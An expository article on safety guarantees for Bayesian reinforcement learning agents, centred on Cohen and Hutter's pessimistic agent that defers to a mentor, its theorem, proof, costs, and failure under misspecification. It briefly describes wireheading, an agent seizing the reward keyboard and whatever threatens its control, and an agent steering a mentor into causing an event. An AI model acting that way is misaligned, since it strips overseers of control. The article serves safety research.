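# What safety guarantees for learning agents assume: avoiding unprecedented events in Bayesian reinforcement learning

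## Why a learning agent cannot be safe without assumptions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error. An agent acts, observes what follows, receives a score for how well it is doing, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher scores. But an agent cannot recover from some errors. As *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) points out, a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash, however well it drives afterwards.

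A safety guarantee for a learning agent is a theorem that if the agent, its environment and any human helper meet certain conditions, then with high probability the agent avoids some kind of harm. Many of these theorems concern Bayesian agents, which keep a set of candidate models of their environment and reweight them as evidence comes in. For example, Cohen and Hutter (2020) proved in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an unprecedented event, even if nobody has defined the event. No guarantee of this sort can be true without conditions, as an example with two actions proves.

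### Actions, histories and value

At each time step, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, usually a number between 0 and 1. The history is the full record of actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that uses the history to choose the next action or assign probabilities to the possible actions. The environment is a rule that uses the history and the latest action to assign probabilities to the next observation and reward. The symbol μ stands for the true environment.

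Textbooks usually assume something simpler, a Markov decision process, in which the latest observation (the "state") contains everything relevant to what comes next. This assumption often fails in ordinary life. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a trip to the supermarket, where the shopper must remember what is missing at home because the shelves don't show it. The theorems discussed here therefore let μ depend on the entire history. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, describe an extreme case, an environment that shows the agent nothing and gives a reward of 1 only when the agent outputs "prime" or "composite" and the word correctly describes the number of the current step. No step in that environment repeats an earlier one. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden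 Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, observe that developers increasingly deploy AI agents in settings where the textbook assumptions do not hold.

To compare policies one needs a single score. The value of a policy is the reward it can expect from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

V = (1 − γ) × the expected sum of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. The factor (1 − γ) only rescales the value so that receiving a reward of 1 forever has value 1. With γ = 0.9, ten rewards of 1 followed by nothing have a value of about 0.65. With γ = 0.99, the same ten rewards have a value of less than 0.1, because a more patient agent gives more weight to the rewards of 0 that follow. How bad a permanent loss seems to the agent therefore depends partly on γ.

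### Prior, posterior and model class

The agent does not know μ. It starts with a model class M, the set of candidate environments it considers possible, and gives each candidate ν a positive prior weight w(ν). The weights sum to 1. After each observation, the agent multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that candidate assigned to the observation, then rescales the weights to sum to 1 again, which gives the posterior.

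Suppose a delivery robot has two models of a corridor. Under the model "clear", a trip succeeds 90% of the time, and under "crowded", 50% of the time. The robot starts with a weight of 0.2 on "clear" and 0.8 on "crowded". Then three trips in a row succeed, which has probability 0.9³ = 0.729 under "clear" and 0.5³ = 0.125 under "crowded". Multiplying these by the starting weights gives 0.2 × 0.729 = 0.1458 and 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.1. Dividing each product by their sum gives a posterior of about 0.59 for "clear" and 0.41 for "crowded", so "clear" is now the more probable model.

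By the same arithmetic, a model that starts with weight zero stays at zero, whatever the evidence. And if two models gave the same probabilities to everything seen so far, the ratio between their weights has not changed. Suppose a third model agreed with "clear" about the corridor but predicted disaster on the stairs. Three thousand safe trips along the corridor would not lower its weight relative to "clear". Only evidence about the stairs could do that, and the agent would get it most directly by taking them.

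### The two-action trap

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) reduces the problem to two actions, a and b. In one environment, a gives a reward of 1 every time, but taking b even once moves the agent into a state where the reward is 0 forever, whatever it does next. In the other environment, the roles of a and b are swapped. A situation from which the agent cannot regain the lost value is called a trap. Leike credits a similar example, with a "heaven" and a "hell", to work by Marcus Hutter from 2005.

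At the first step the agent has seen nothing, so it picks a with the same probability p in both environments. Where b is fatal, the agent survives the first step with probability p, so its value is at most p. Where a is fatal, its value is at most 1 − p. These bounds add up to 1, so the agent's value is at most ½ in at least one of the environments. An agent that knew its environment would get 1 in either.

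This shortfall is usually measured as regret, the value an agent loses compared with a benchmark policy, which here is the best policy for someone who knows μ. Over m steps, without discounting, the expected regret is at least (1 − p)m in one environment and at least pm in the other, so in one of them it is at least m/2. Researchers call this linear regret and treat it as a failure to learn, because the average loss per step does not shrink toward zero however long the agent runs. The m/2 bound holds however the agent arrives at p, so a better algorithm or a larger computer cannot lower it.

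The wrong action is so harmful because its effect is permanent. If it took away ten steps of reward instead of all future reward, the agent could try both actions, lose about ten points, and choose correctly from then on. Over a million steps, that loss is negligible. Most of the optimistic results in learning theory concern worlds like this, where the agent can recover from its mistakes.

A Bayesian prior does not solve the problem either. An agent that assigns probability 0.99 to the environment where action a gives high reward will choose a, and will do very well if it is in that environment. If it isn't, it loses everything at the first step, with no earlier evidence of the danger. Relying on the 0.99 is a gamble unless someone had good grounds for it.

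A weaker standard, asymptotic optimality, may be tolerable as a definition of competence but is useless as a definition of safety. It requires only that, in the long run, an agent does as well as anyone could from the position it is then in. Every policy earns 0 inside the trap, so an agent that has walked into it meets this standard perfectly. Lattimore and Hutter, who defined the notion in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), acknowledged this problem and thought it seemed unavoidable for learning in environments with traps.

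### What can break the tie

The agent needs something from outside to tell the two environments apart. A designer can tell it which action is fatal, or we can assume that the world contains no traps. The agent can also ask a helper who knows which action is fatal. In the example, one request for help reduces the regret to zero, because the agent lets the helper act at the first step, sees which action earns a reward of 1, and repeats it forever.

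The example makes a helper seem more useful than it generally is, though, because every later step looks just like the first. In richer settings, new kinds of situation keep turning up. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, an agent with a helper either asks for help constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. Kosoy's regret bound for an agent with an advisor accordingly adds conditions on both the advisor and the models. Safety is still hard to achieve without help. Ebtekar and Cohen state that an agent cannot guarantee safety on its own in fully general environments. The theorems rely mainly on four assumptions.

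Realisability is the assumption that the true environment is in the model class, so that w(μ) is greater than zero. Game theorists say that such a prior contains a "grain of truth", as *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains. When the assumption fails, the failure is called misspecification. For example, a doctor who considers only flu and a cold will never diagnose a patient's malaria, because each test result only shifts confidence between two wrong answers.

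Ergodicity means, loosely, that the agent can get back to every state from every other, so no mistake is permanent. Definitions differ: Cohen, Catt and Hutter require only that some suitable policy leads back, whereas Leike requires that every policy eventually does. Leike's example is a video game, which restarts after a loss. A robot that drives off a cliff cannot start again, and *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) argues more generally that most physical systems would break before they had explored much.

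"Ergodic" also has a second sense. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) calls a stream of rewards ergodic when the average over many parallel runs equals the average over one very long run. Its example is a delivery robot that can take a safe route worth 80 points a trip, or a shortcut through a crowd worth 90 points with a 1% chance on each trip that someone destroys the robot. The shortcut averages about 89 points a trip. But a robot that always takes it completes only 99 deliveries on average before it is destroyed, for a lifetime total of about 8,900 points, and a robot on the safe route passes that total on trip 112. The crowd is also a trap in the sense used here, although chance decides which trip destroys the robot, and it need not be the first.

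Suppose an agent behaves as badly as possible up to some step and as well as possible afterwards. Under Leike's definition, the environment is recoverable if, as that step moves later, the value this agent can still obtain approaches the value available to an agent that behaved well all along. The agent does not have to return to an earlier state. For example, a family that breaks a vase never gets the same vase back, but it can soon own one that is just as good.

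A mentor is a person or a trusted policy that can choose an action in the agent's place. A deferral is a step at which the agent lets the mentor choose. Plaut and colleagues suggest a doctor who oversees AI surgeons and takes over in tricky cases, or a backup driver in an autonomous car. In Ebtekar and Cohen's scheme, the mentor only needs to know some safe action and doesn't have to recognise every dangerous one.

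### Two kinds of guarantee

Theorems called safety guarantees can establish quite different things. Cohen and Hutter's theorem concerns an unprecedented event E, formally a set of histories ending in an action, none of which has yet occurred. With high probability, the agent will never be the first to cause E, so if E does happen, the mentor will have chosen the action that first caused it.

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) seek an upper bound on the true probability that a given action causes harm in a given situation. They illustrate the approach with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the available data. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which one. If three members put the risk of an action at 1%, 2% and 30%, the average is 11%, which is far too low if the third member is right. The highest estimate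 is never below the correct member's estimate, so a cautious agent uses the highest one. In practice the theories are not equally credible, and Bengio and colleagues adjust for this with posterior weights. Their bound also holds only with a certain probability, so there is a chance that the bound is wrong, separate from the chance that the action does harm.

If an agent runs a chemical plant where nobody has ever opened a certain valve under pressure, a guarantee against unprecedented events covers only the first opening. If the human operator opens the valve under pressure once, the guarantee no longer covers that event, and the agent may do the same every day from then on. Because the guarantee doesn't require defining harm in advance, it restricts harmless new events as well as harmful ones.

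A bound on harm applies to the hundredth opening as much as to the first, but it requires some account of harm, even a vague one, to which the models can assign probabilities. It also permits small risks, which add up. Bengio and colleagues calculate that an agent which accepts a 10% chance of death at each of 25 steps has about a 93% chance of dying.

Neither guarantee implies the other, because an agent that respects precedent can repeat an old disaster, and an agent that keeps every risk below 1% can still cause an unprecedented one. The two guarantees may also need different assumptions. Both published proofs assume that the true environment, μ, has positive prior weight, but one derives a conclusion about the agent's own record and the other about a probability that depends only on μ. Whether the conclusion still holds without that assumption is therefore a separate question for each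 proof.

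## A pessimistic agent that avoids being first

Cohen and Hutter designed their 2020 agent for environments too complex for designers to list every bad outcome and program the agent to avoid each one. In a simple world, designers could restrict the agent to actions it has watched a mentor take in the same state, but in a complex world the agent rarely sees the same state twice. And if the world changes over time, an action that was safe for the mentor may later be dangerous.

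Cohen and Hutter's agent judges each plan by the worst outcome that its more credible models predict. The restriction to credible models matters because worst-case agents, which researchers had studied since the 1990s, can be too pessimistic. In experiments in 2003, Chris Gaskett found that extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

### How the agent chooses an action

The agent starts with a model class M that is countable, meaning that someone could list its members one by one, perhaps without end. It also has a countable set of mentor-models, each of which is a policy that the mentor might be following. It updates its weights on the environments after every step, and its weights on the mentor-models only after steps at which the mentor acted. At each step it does the following:

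1. It ranks the models in M by posterior weight.
2. It keeps models from the top of the ranking down until their weights add up to more than β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer sets.
3. It gives every policy the lowest value that any of the kept models predicts for it, and finds the policy for which this worst-case value is highest.
4. It either takes that policy's next action or defers to the mentor.

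Suppose four models have weights of 0.60, 0.25, 0.12 and 0.03. With β = 0.8, the agent keeps the top two, which together have a weight of 0.85. With β = 0.95, it keeps the top three. If the top two models each give a plan a value of 0.9 and the third gives it 0.1, the plan's worst-case value is 0.9 with β = 0.8 and 0.1 with β = 0.95. A higher β therefore makes the agent more pessimistic, and Cohen and Hutter call an agent with β = 0.95 "95% pessimistic".

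An agent that kept every model would be useless with the rich model classes that the safety theorem requires. Such a class includes models in which the reward drops to 0 forever at the next step, whatever the agent does. Every plan would then have a worst-case value of almost 0, and the agent would have no basis for choosing between them.

To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one environment and one mentor-model at random, each with a probability equal to its posterior weight. It calculates X, the value of following that mentor-model in that environment, and compares it with Y, the worst-case value of its own best plan. It defers if X is greater than Y + Z, where Z is a positive random number redrawn at each step. For example, if Z is uniform between 0 and 2, X is 0.8 and Y is 0.5, the agent defers when Z is below 0.3, which has probability 0.15. The agent is more likely to defer when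 the mentor might plausibly gain more.

The agent also defers whenever Y is 0, meaning even its best plan could turn out as badly as possible. Cohen and Hutter call this the zero condition, and the safety proof relies on it. The sampling rule lets the agent learn what the mentor knows.

### The theorem and its conditions

The main safety result is the Probably Respecting Precedent theorem. It gives a lower limit for the probability that the agent is never the first to cause an event E:

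P(the agent is never first to cause E) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (c_E w(μ))

This covers the agent's whole lifetime, however long. The constant c_E > 0 depends on E and compares the prior weights of two models defined in the proof. With c_E and w(μ) fixed, moving β closer to 1 makes the chance of failure as small as the designer likes.

The theorem requires the true environment to be in M. Otherwise, w(μ) is 0, the fraction is undefined, and the theorem gives no protection.

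M must also contain a worst-case copy of the true environment μ for the event E. This model, μ_E, matches μ exactly until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. Adding μ_E by hand would require knowing μ and E, so Cohen and Hutter make M large enough that it must contain μ_E. Their M contains every environment that a program can simulate within certain limits on time and memory. They choose the limits so that adding a detector for E to a program in the class gives another program in the class.

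This limits how complicated E can be. A program that simulates μ_E has to simulate μ and also check at every step whether E has just happened. Suppose the programs in M may use computing time proportional to t³ by step t. If each check takes time proportional to t², then t checks take time proportional to t³, which is still within the limit. In general, Cohen and Hutter allow E only if a program can recognise it within the time limit divided by t, and within the memory limit. They mention that the proof would also work for any other class in which adding a detector for E to a model always gives another model in the class.

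Small model classes usually lack this property. The delivery robot with only the models "clear" and "crowded" has no model in which the stairs are deadly, so no value of β would make it careful about stairs.

The designers need to know only that some program within the limits could recognise E, and they do not have to write it. In his online summary of his result with Hutter, Cohen gives the example "Everyone is probably about to be dead." He also warns that an action which causes E only later counts as a different event, and that recognising that event may take more computation than the limits allow.

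Finally, the proof assumes that rewards have a known minimum, here 0. No plan can have a value below 0, so a model that predicts rewards of 0 forever always gives the worst-case value. The proof doesn't depend on the mentor's character, which matters only for the further conclusion that E will never happen at all.

### The proof

Let c_E = w(μ_E)/w(μ) be the prior weight of the worst-case copy divided by that of the true model. Until E happens, the two models assign the same probability to everything the agent observes, like the two corridor models that differed only about the stairs. The copy's posterior weight therefore stays exactly c_E times the true model's.

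The posterior weight of the true model can fall, because the evidence may by chance favour a false model for a while. The proof needs a limit on how far this weight is likely to fall. Cohen and Hutter derive one from the inverse of the weight, which is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next observation equals its current value.

In the corridor example, suppose that "clear" is true and has a weight of 0.2, so its inverse is 5. With probability 0.9 the next trip succeeds, the weight rises to 0.18/0.58, and the inverse falls to about 3.22. With probability 0.1 the trip fails, the weight falls to 0.02/0.42, and the inverse rises to 21. The expected inverse after the trip is 0.9 × 3.22 + 0.1 × 21, which is again 5.

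This holds in general because the true probabilities cancel. By Bayes' rule, the truth's inverse weight is the probability that all the agent's models together assign to the history, divided by w(μ) times the probability that μ assigns to it. Its expected value after the next observation is the sum of each possible result times its true probability. After the cancellation, this sum equals the current inverse weight times the sum of the agent's own probabilities for the next observation, which is 1.

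By Doob's martingale inequality, a martingale that is never negative has a probability of at most 1/c of ever reaching c times its starting value. If the probability were higher, a gambler could buy in at the start of a fair game, sell on reaching c times the price, and expect a profit. The probability that the weight on the truth ever falls to w(μ)/c is therefore at most 1/c. If "clear" is true and starts at 0.2, the chance that its weight ever falls to 0.002 is at most 1%. The inequality holds for every policy, which is essential because the agent's own choices affect what evidence it sees.

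To fall to (1 − β)/c_E, the truth's weight would have to shrink by a factor of c_E w(μ)/(1 − β). The probability that this ever happens is at most (1 − β)/(c_E w(μ)), which is the failure probability in the theorem. Otherwise, the truth's weight stays above (1 − β)/c_E forever, so the copy's weight stays above 1 − β as long as E has not happened.

The agent always keeps a model with more than 1 − β of the total weight, because the other models together weigh less than β and the kept models must together weigh more than β. So the agent keeps the worst-case copy. Any policy whose next action would cause E has a value of 0 in that copy, and therefore a worst-case value of 0. If some other policy has a positive worst-case value, the agent prefers it. Otherwise, the zero condition holds and the agent defers. In both cases, the agent itself does not cause E.

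The bound has a simpler form. Since c_E is w(μ_E)/w(μ), the product c_E w(μ) is just w(μ_E), and the probability of failure is at most

(1 − β) / w(μ_E)

This is the share of the posterior that the designer lets the agent ignore, divided by the prior weight of the worst-case copy.

The proof also covers many events at once. If the truth's weight stays above (1 − β)/c, the agent is never the first to cause any event whose constant is c or more. Their failure probabilities therefore do not add up the way they would if each event needed a separate condition to hold.

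The proof also shows why the protection ends when E happens, as with the valve in the chemical plant. If the mentor causes E and the agent then observes a positive reward, the copy's weight drops to 0 and stays there, because the copy had assigned that observation probability 0.

In one of two further results, Cohen and Hutter consider the event E that someone takes an action the mentor would have no chance of taking. The mentor never causes E, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent is probably never the first to cause it, so E probably never happens. This result requires a program within the limits that can tell which actions the mentor would never take. It doesn't protect against an action the mentor would take once in a billion times, because taking that action doesn't count as E.

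The other result is that, with the same probability as in the theorem, every plan has a worst-case value of 0 from the moment it would first cause E. By its own pessimistic estimate, the agent therefore cannot get more reward by causing E, so it has no reason to work towards it.

### A lever nobody has pulled

Let E be the event that someone pulls a certain lever. Suppose an agent has only two models, the true environment with a weight of 0.9 and its worst-case copy with a weight of 0.1. Ordinary work gives a reward of 0.6 per step in both. In the true environment, pulling the lever permanently raises the reward to 0.9 per step. It also vents poisonous gas into the building next door, but this does not affect the reward. In the copy, pulling the lever permanently reduces the reward to 0.

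With β = 0.95, the truth's weight of 0.9 is not enough, so the agent keeps the copy as well. The worst-case value is then 0 for pulling the lever and 0.6 for ordinary work, so the agent leaves the lever alone. With β = 0.85, the agent keeps only the truth. Pulling the lever is then worth 0.9 and ordinary work 0.6, so the agent pulls the lever.

The less pessimistic agent correctly predicts how the lever will affect its reward. The more pessimistic agent avoids the gas, even though none of its models needs to contain any information about gas being bad. For the same reason, it would also avoid the lever if the lever only improved the lighting, and would give up 0.3 of reward per step indefinitely.

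Waiting does not change either agent's mind, because both models agree about ordinary work.

The mentor can change this. Suppose the more pessimistic agent is certain that the mentor would pull the lever. With probability 0.9 it samples the true environment, where the mentor's policy is worth 0.9, or 0.3 more than the agent's own worst-case value. If Z is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent then defers with probability 0.15. So at each step there is a 13.5% chance that the agent defers and the mentor pulls the lever. The reward of 0.9 rules out the copy, and from then on the agent will pull such levers itself.

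In this example the agent will certainly not pull the lever first, but the theorem guarantees much less. The copy has a prior weight of 0.1, so at β = 0.95 the bound on the probability of failure is 0.05/0.1, or 50%. The bound is loose because it allows for misleading evidence, which cannot occur when the only two models agree about everything seen so far. At β = 0.85 the bound is 150%, so it guarantees nothing.

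### How close β must be to 1

Realistic weights are much smaller than 0.1. Suppose that w(μ) is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, that c_E is 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, and that the designers want the probability of failure to be at most 1%. Then

1 − β ≤ 0.01 × 2⁻¹⁰ × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹²

So β must be about 0.99999999999, which means the agent may ignore only a hundred-billionth of its posterior probability. If a plan ends badly in any of the remaining models, the agent must avoid it or refer it to the mentor.

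Even these weights are large by the standard of a prior that theorists often use, which halves a model's weight for each additional bit in the program that describes it. Under that prior, a weight of 2⁻²⁰ means a program of about 20 bits, less than three letters of ordinary text take up. If a program for the true environment needed 1,000 bits and c_E stayed the same, 1 − β would have to be about 10⁻³⁰⁶.

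Cohen and Hutter reply that the factor w(μ) "is less of a bother than it appears". The mentor can choose the first N actions while the agent learns from the results, and the agent then starts acting with its posterior as its new prior. If the evidence raises the truth's weight from 2⁻²⁰ to ½, 1 − β can be about 5 × 10⁻⁶, roughly half a million times larger than before.

That reply deals with only one of the two factors. If the mentor avoids E during the training period, the truth and its worst-case copy gain weight together, and c_E stays at 2⁻¹⁰. Even if the truth had nearly all the weight, 1 − β could be at most about 10⁻⁵.

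For a complicated event, c_E is much smaller. If detecting the event added 100 bits to the program, the prior that penalises long programs would make c_E about 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Then 1 − β could be at most about 8 × 10⁻³³, however long the mentor had been in charge. In general, according to Cohen's summary, more complicated events require a higher β.

The designers also have to choose β without knowing w(μ) or c_E. To calculate these, they would have to know the true environment and be able to describe E, and the agent is meant to work without either. In practice they would need to argue that the weights are no smaller than some limit, which amounts to arguing that the world and the disaster are simple enough. Ebtekar and Cohen, whose 2026 agent succeeds this one, call the 2020 bound looser than theirs because it depends on the complexity of the environment.

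### Performance in the long run

An agent that always deferred to the mentor would trivially satisfy the safety theorem, so Cohen and Hutter also prove that their agent becomes competent and independent. These proofs further assume that the mentor's true policy is among the mentor-models and that real rewards never fall below some fixed positive number. The agent still considers a reward of 0 possible but never receives one, so the zero condition eventually stops occurring. If the operators gave rewards below the minimum, the performance results would fail, but the safety theorem would still hold.

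With probability 1, the agent's policy is, in the limit, at least as valuable as the mentor's. The proof starts from the fact that, in Bayesian learning, if the true model is in the class, every other model either comes to make the same predictions about the future or loses all its weight. So the models the agent keeps eventually all predict the results of its usual behaviour correctly.

Suppose that the mentor's policy kept being better than the agent's by some fixed margin. The sampling rule would then keep giving control to the mentor, sometimes for several steps in a row, and the kept models would become accurate about those steps too. If the mentor's advantage came from those steps, the agent would see this and copy the mentor, so the advantage would have to come from later steps. The same argument applies to those later steps, so the advantage would have to lie further and further in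 the future. Eventually discounting would make it smaller than the margin, which is a contradiction.

The probability of deferring also tends to 0, but this does not imply that the agent eventually stops deferring. For example, an agent that deferred with probability 1/t at step t would defer about 14 times in the first million steps, and the expected total would grow without limit.

Neither result includes a rate, because traps rule out regret bounds in general environments. The comparison with the mentor is also lenient, because it starts from whatever state the agent's earlier errors have led to. Plaut and colleagues point out that asymptotic optimality has the same weakness. If the agent wrecks half of a factory, the theorem compares its later performance with that of a mentor running the remaining half. Only the safety theorem limits what the agent does to the factory, and it covers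 only events that have not happened before.

A very pessimistic agent does not necessarily behave like its mentor, as Cohen and Hutter show with an example. The mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives ½, so the mentor earns ¾ per step on average. For every value of the pessimism parameter β, the agent's long-run share of heads is above one half with probability 1.

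This is because the agent has to match a value of ¾ at every late step, even when it is about to choose tails. With γ = 0.9, a policy that alternates between tails and heads, starting with tails, has a value of only about 0.737, because the lower reward comes first and the higher one is discounted. The agent therefore has to choose heads more often than it would by alternating.

Suppose an observer records the choices to find out whether the coin is fair or slightly biased towards heads. If the mentor made every choice, the observer would have only a small chance of ever becoming 99% certain of a bias. With the agent, the observer becomes that certain with probability 1.

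This outcome is compatible with the safety theorem. A simple program can recognise the event "the observer becomes 99% certain", so if β is close enough to 1, the agent is unlikely to make the choice that first takes the observer past 99%. Someone makes that choice with probability 1, so it is very probably the mentor, flipping a fair coin as usual after the agent's earlier choices have brought the observer close to the threshold. The concern is that a mentor who would rarely cause E alone may cause it in a situation the agent has created.

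### Doubts about usefulness and cost

The theorem doesn't establish whether any value of β makes the agent both safe and useful, and Cohen acknowledges in the summary that this is unclear. A more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts acting, and one pessimistic enough to be safe might never become much better than a human. In a comment on the summary, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah discussed the worry that such an agent may end up always deferring. The probability of deferral tends to 0 for every β below 1, so the agent cannot defer every time forever, but it could do so for as long as anyone runs it. Shah also doubted that a method with no information about human values could rule out all catastrophes and still be useful enough to replace other kinds of AI.

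Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a pessimistic agent could be useful. They suggest, hesitantly, that people very often fail to notice patterns that are 99% likely to be real given what those people have seen, and that a 99% pessimistic agent could exploit these patterns. This is plausible for β = 0.99. But the example with a 1% failure limit required a β with eleven nines after the decimal point, and far fewer patterns are that certain. The argument for usefulness therefore applies to a much less pessimistic agent than the argument for safety does.

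A lower β might still prevent some disasters. Suppose operators type in the agent's rewards on a keyboard. The agent may have one model in which reward depends on how satisfied the operators are, and another in which it depends on which keys someone presses. If the agent believed the second model, it would have a reason to seize the keyboard, and perhaps everything else that could threaten its control of the keyboard. Researchers call this wireheading. If the agent keeps both models, the plan has a low worst-case value, because under the first model seizing the keyboard would leave the operators unsatisfied and so earn little reward.

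Cohen thinks this would take a much lower β than the theorem needs to make the chance of failure very small when the event to avoid is everyone's death. The argument works only if the first model has enough weight for the agent to keep it. Cohen and Hutter do not claim to have proved that it would have enough, and they advise taking the worrying half of the argument more seriously than the reassuring half.

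Computation is a separate obstacle. Cohen calls the agent "definitely not tractable" in a summary, and according to the paper, it is practical only for very simple model classes. The paper's algorithm for an approximate version considers every sequence of actions, observations and rewards up to a planning horizon. A world with two actions, two observations and two rewards has eight combinations per step. With γ = 0.9 and an error of 0.1 in the value, the horizon is 22 steps, so there are 8²² (about 7 × 10¹⁹) sequences. The agent would have to go through all of them at each step, for each model it keeps.

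Cohen has suggested approximating the search for the worst model with an adversary, a second program that looks for a simple model which fits past observations but makes the agent's plan turn out badly. Such a program might be practical to build, but the proof depends on the agent always keeping the worst-case copy. If the adversary failed to find that copy even once, the agent could pull the lever. Cohen accepts that approximations may ruin the safety results.

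Three years later, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (Cohen, 2023) still listed more efficient ways of measuring uncertainty among the agent's needs. The thesis contributes a faster method for Gaussian processes, which are statistical models that attach a margin of error to each prediction. Computing time usually grows with the cube of the amount of data, but with Cohen's method it grows only slightly faster than the amount of data. The method makes large regression problems easier, but it does not supply a model class that contains the true environment and its worst-case copies.

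## When the true environment is not among the models

The proof about the pessimistic agent tracks the posterior weight of the true environment μ, so it does not apply if μ is not among the agent's models. In that case the conclusion itself can be false, so no other argument could prove it in general. In one counterexample, an agent whose models are right about everything except an indicator light pulls a forbidden lever by its ninth step.

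### What a true model does for a learner

A Bayesian agent predicts by averaging its models' predictions, weighted by their posterior weights. The probability it assigns to an entire history is at least w(μ), the prior weight of μ, times the probability that μ assigns to that history. Suppose μ predicts every observation with certainty and has a prior weight of 2⁻²⁰. Then the agent assigns the true history a probability of at least 2⁻²⁰, however long the history gets. Each time the agent gives a probability of ½ or less to what happens next, the probability it assigns to the history at least halves, so this can happen at most 20 times.

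When chance plays a part, the same argument limits the relative entropy (or Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the truth and the agent's predictions:

D(μ‖ν) = the expected value, under μ, of ln(μ's probability for what happens / ν's probability for it)

The relative entropy from the truth to the agent's predictions is zero if the two agree and positive otherwise. Its expected total over all time steps is at most ln(1/w(μ)), or about 13.9 for a weight of 2⁻²⁰. Because this total is finite, the errors approach zero.

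In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a stronger result, which covers the distant future as well as the next step. If someone's beliefs give positive probability to every event that truly has positive probability, their predictions merge with the truth, meaning that the largest disagreement over all future events, including those that depend on the whole infinite future, tends to 0 with probability 1. Cohen and Hutter's performance results rest on a version of this for individual models. They prove it by showing that when μ is in the class, every model's posterior weight converges and the limits add up to 1.

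Merging covers only what the agent's own behaviour lets it observe. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (2026) studies learners who try to find out how an outcome depends on their action x, when the average outcome is α + βx. If they choose the same x forever, they cannot distinguish the true α and β from any other a and b with a + bx = α + βx. For example, suppose a shop can charge 2 or 3 for a product, and average daily sales are 13 − 3 × price. The shop gives this true model a weight of 0.1 and the model 7 − price a weight of 0.9. At a price of 3, both models predict sales of 4 and revenue of 12. At a price of 2, the shop expects revenue of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 14 = 10.4, so if it cares only about the next day, it charges 3. The weights then never change, and the shop never discovers that a price of 2 would bring in 14.

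### The closest wrong model

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, found that when no model is true, the posterior concentrates under certain conditions on a fixed set of models, which may have more than one member. These are the models with the smallest relative entropy from the truth, and *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) sketches why. Each observation multiplies the ratio of two models' weights by the ratio of the probabilities the models gave that observation. The logarithm of the weight ratio is therefore a sum with one term per observation. By the law of large numbers, the average term approaches the difference between the two models' relative entropies, so the closer model's advantage grows exponentially.

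Two models of a fair coin put the probability of heads at 0.4 and 0.7. Their relative entropies from the truth are about 0.020 and 0.087 nats per toss. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the odds favoring the 0.4 model over the 0.7 model have grown by a factor of about 800.

If 0.6 replaces 0.7, both models are equally far from the truth. Each head multiplies the weight of the 0.6 model, relative to the other, by 1.5, and each tail divides it by 1.5, so the ratio is 1.5 to the power of heads minus tails. That difference is a random walk, which reaches every whole number, positive and negative, infinitely often. A lead of 12 heads makes the agent more than 99% sure of the 0.6 model, and a lead of 12 tails makes it as sure of the 0.4 model, so it will alternate between the two infinitely often. After 10,000 tosses the lead is typically around 100, and there is a 91% chance that the agent is more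 than 99% sure of one of the two wrong models. Berk also gives an example in which the posterior never converges.

If the agent had given the fair coin a prior weight of one in a million, that model would very probably have more than 99% of the weight after 2,000 tosses. Better approximations also help, although they don't stop the swings. With models of 0.499 and 0.501, heads or tails must lead by about 1,150 before the agent is 99% sure of one model. A lead that large is typical only after 1.3 million tosses, and either model is then good enough for most purposes.

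However, relative entropy does not weight prediction errors by their consequences. Suppose a robot's camera records 1,000 pixels of background noise per step, and the robot brakes once every 100 steps. Model A's relative entropy is lower by 0.001 per pixel of noise, or 1 per step. Model B's is lower by 5 per use of the brakes, or 0.05 per step on average. If neither model is true, the posterior favours A, and the robot ends up with the worse model of its brakes.

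Collecting more data does not generally help when the true environment is not among the models. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, contrasts this with a badly chosen prior, whose influence fades as data accumulate in models with finitely many parameters. Jewson also explains that the posterior gives the wrong level of uncertainty. If a statistician unknowingly records every measurement twice and the model treats the copies as independent, the 95% interval for the mean is too narrow by a factor of √2 and contains the true mean only about 83% of the time. The pessimism parameter β has the same problem. Without a true model, the models that a "95% pessimistic" agent keeps may fail to include a good description of the world more than 5% of the time.

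### More models can make it worse

Adding models until one fits can backfire, as Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) found in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. They generated data in which an outcome depended on four inputs, plus noise, and gave a Bayesian learner linear models that used anywhere from 0 to 50 inputs. All the models assumed that the amount of noise was the same everywhere. In fact, a coin toss decided whether each data point was ordinary or "easy", meaning that all its inputs and its outcome were exactly 0, with no noise.

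The class contained a model with the right four inputs and coefficients. This model predicted the average outcome as well as possible and was also the closest in relative entropy. Yet the posterior moved to models with many irrelevant inputs, which predicted badly and were overconfident. The learner recovered only with very large samples, and allowing up to 100 inputs delayed recovery much further. In a control experiment where the noise really was constant, the extra inputs made essentially no difference.

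The easy points cause trouble even though they lie exactly on the correct line. An average over complex models can predict a narrow range of outcomes at those points and a wide range elsewhere, which no single model in the class can do. The average therefore gives the data a higher probability than the best single model does, even though the average's errors are larger. Grünwald and van Ommen call their set-up "evilly chosen" and say more study is needed to find out whether real data behave like this.

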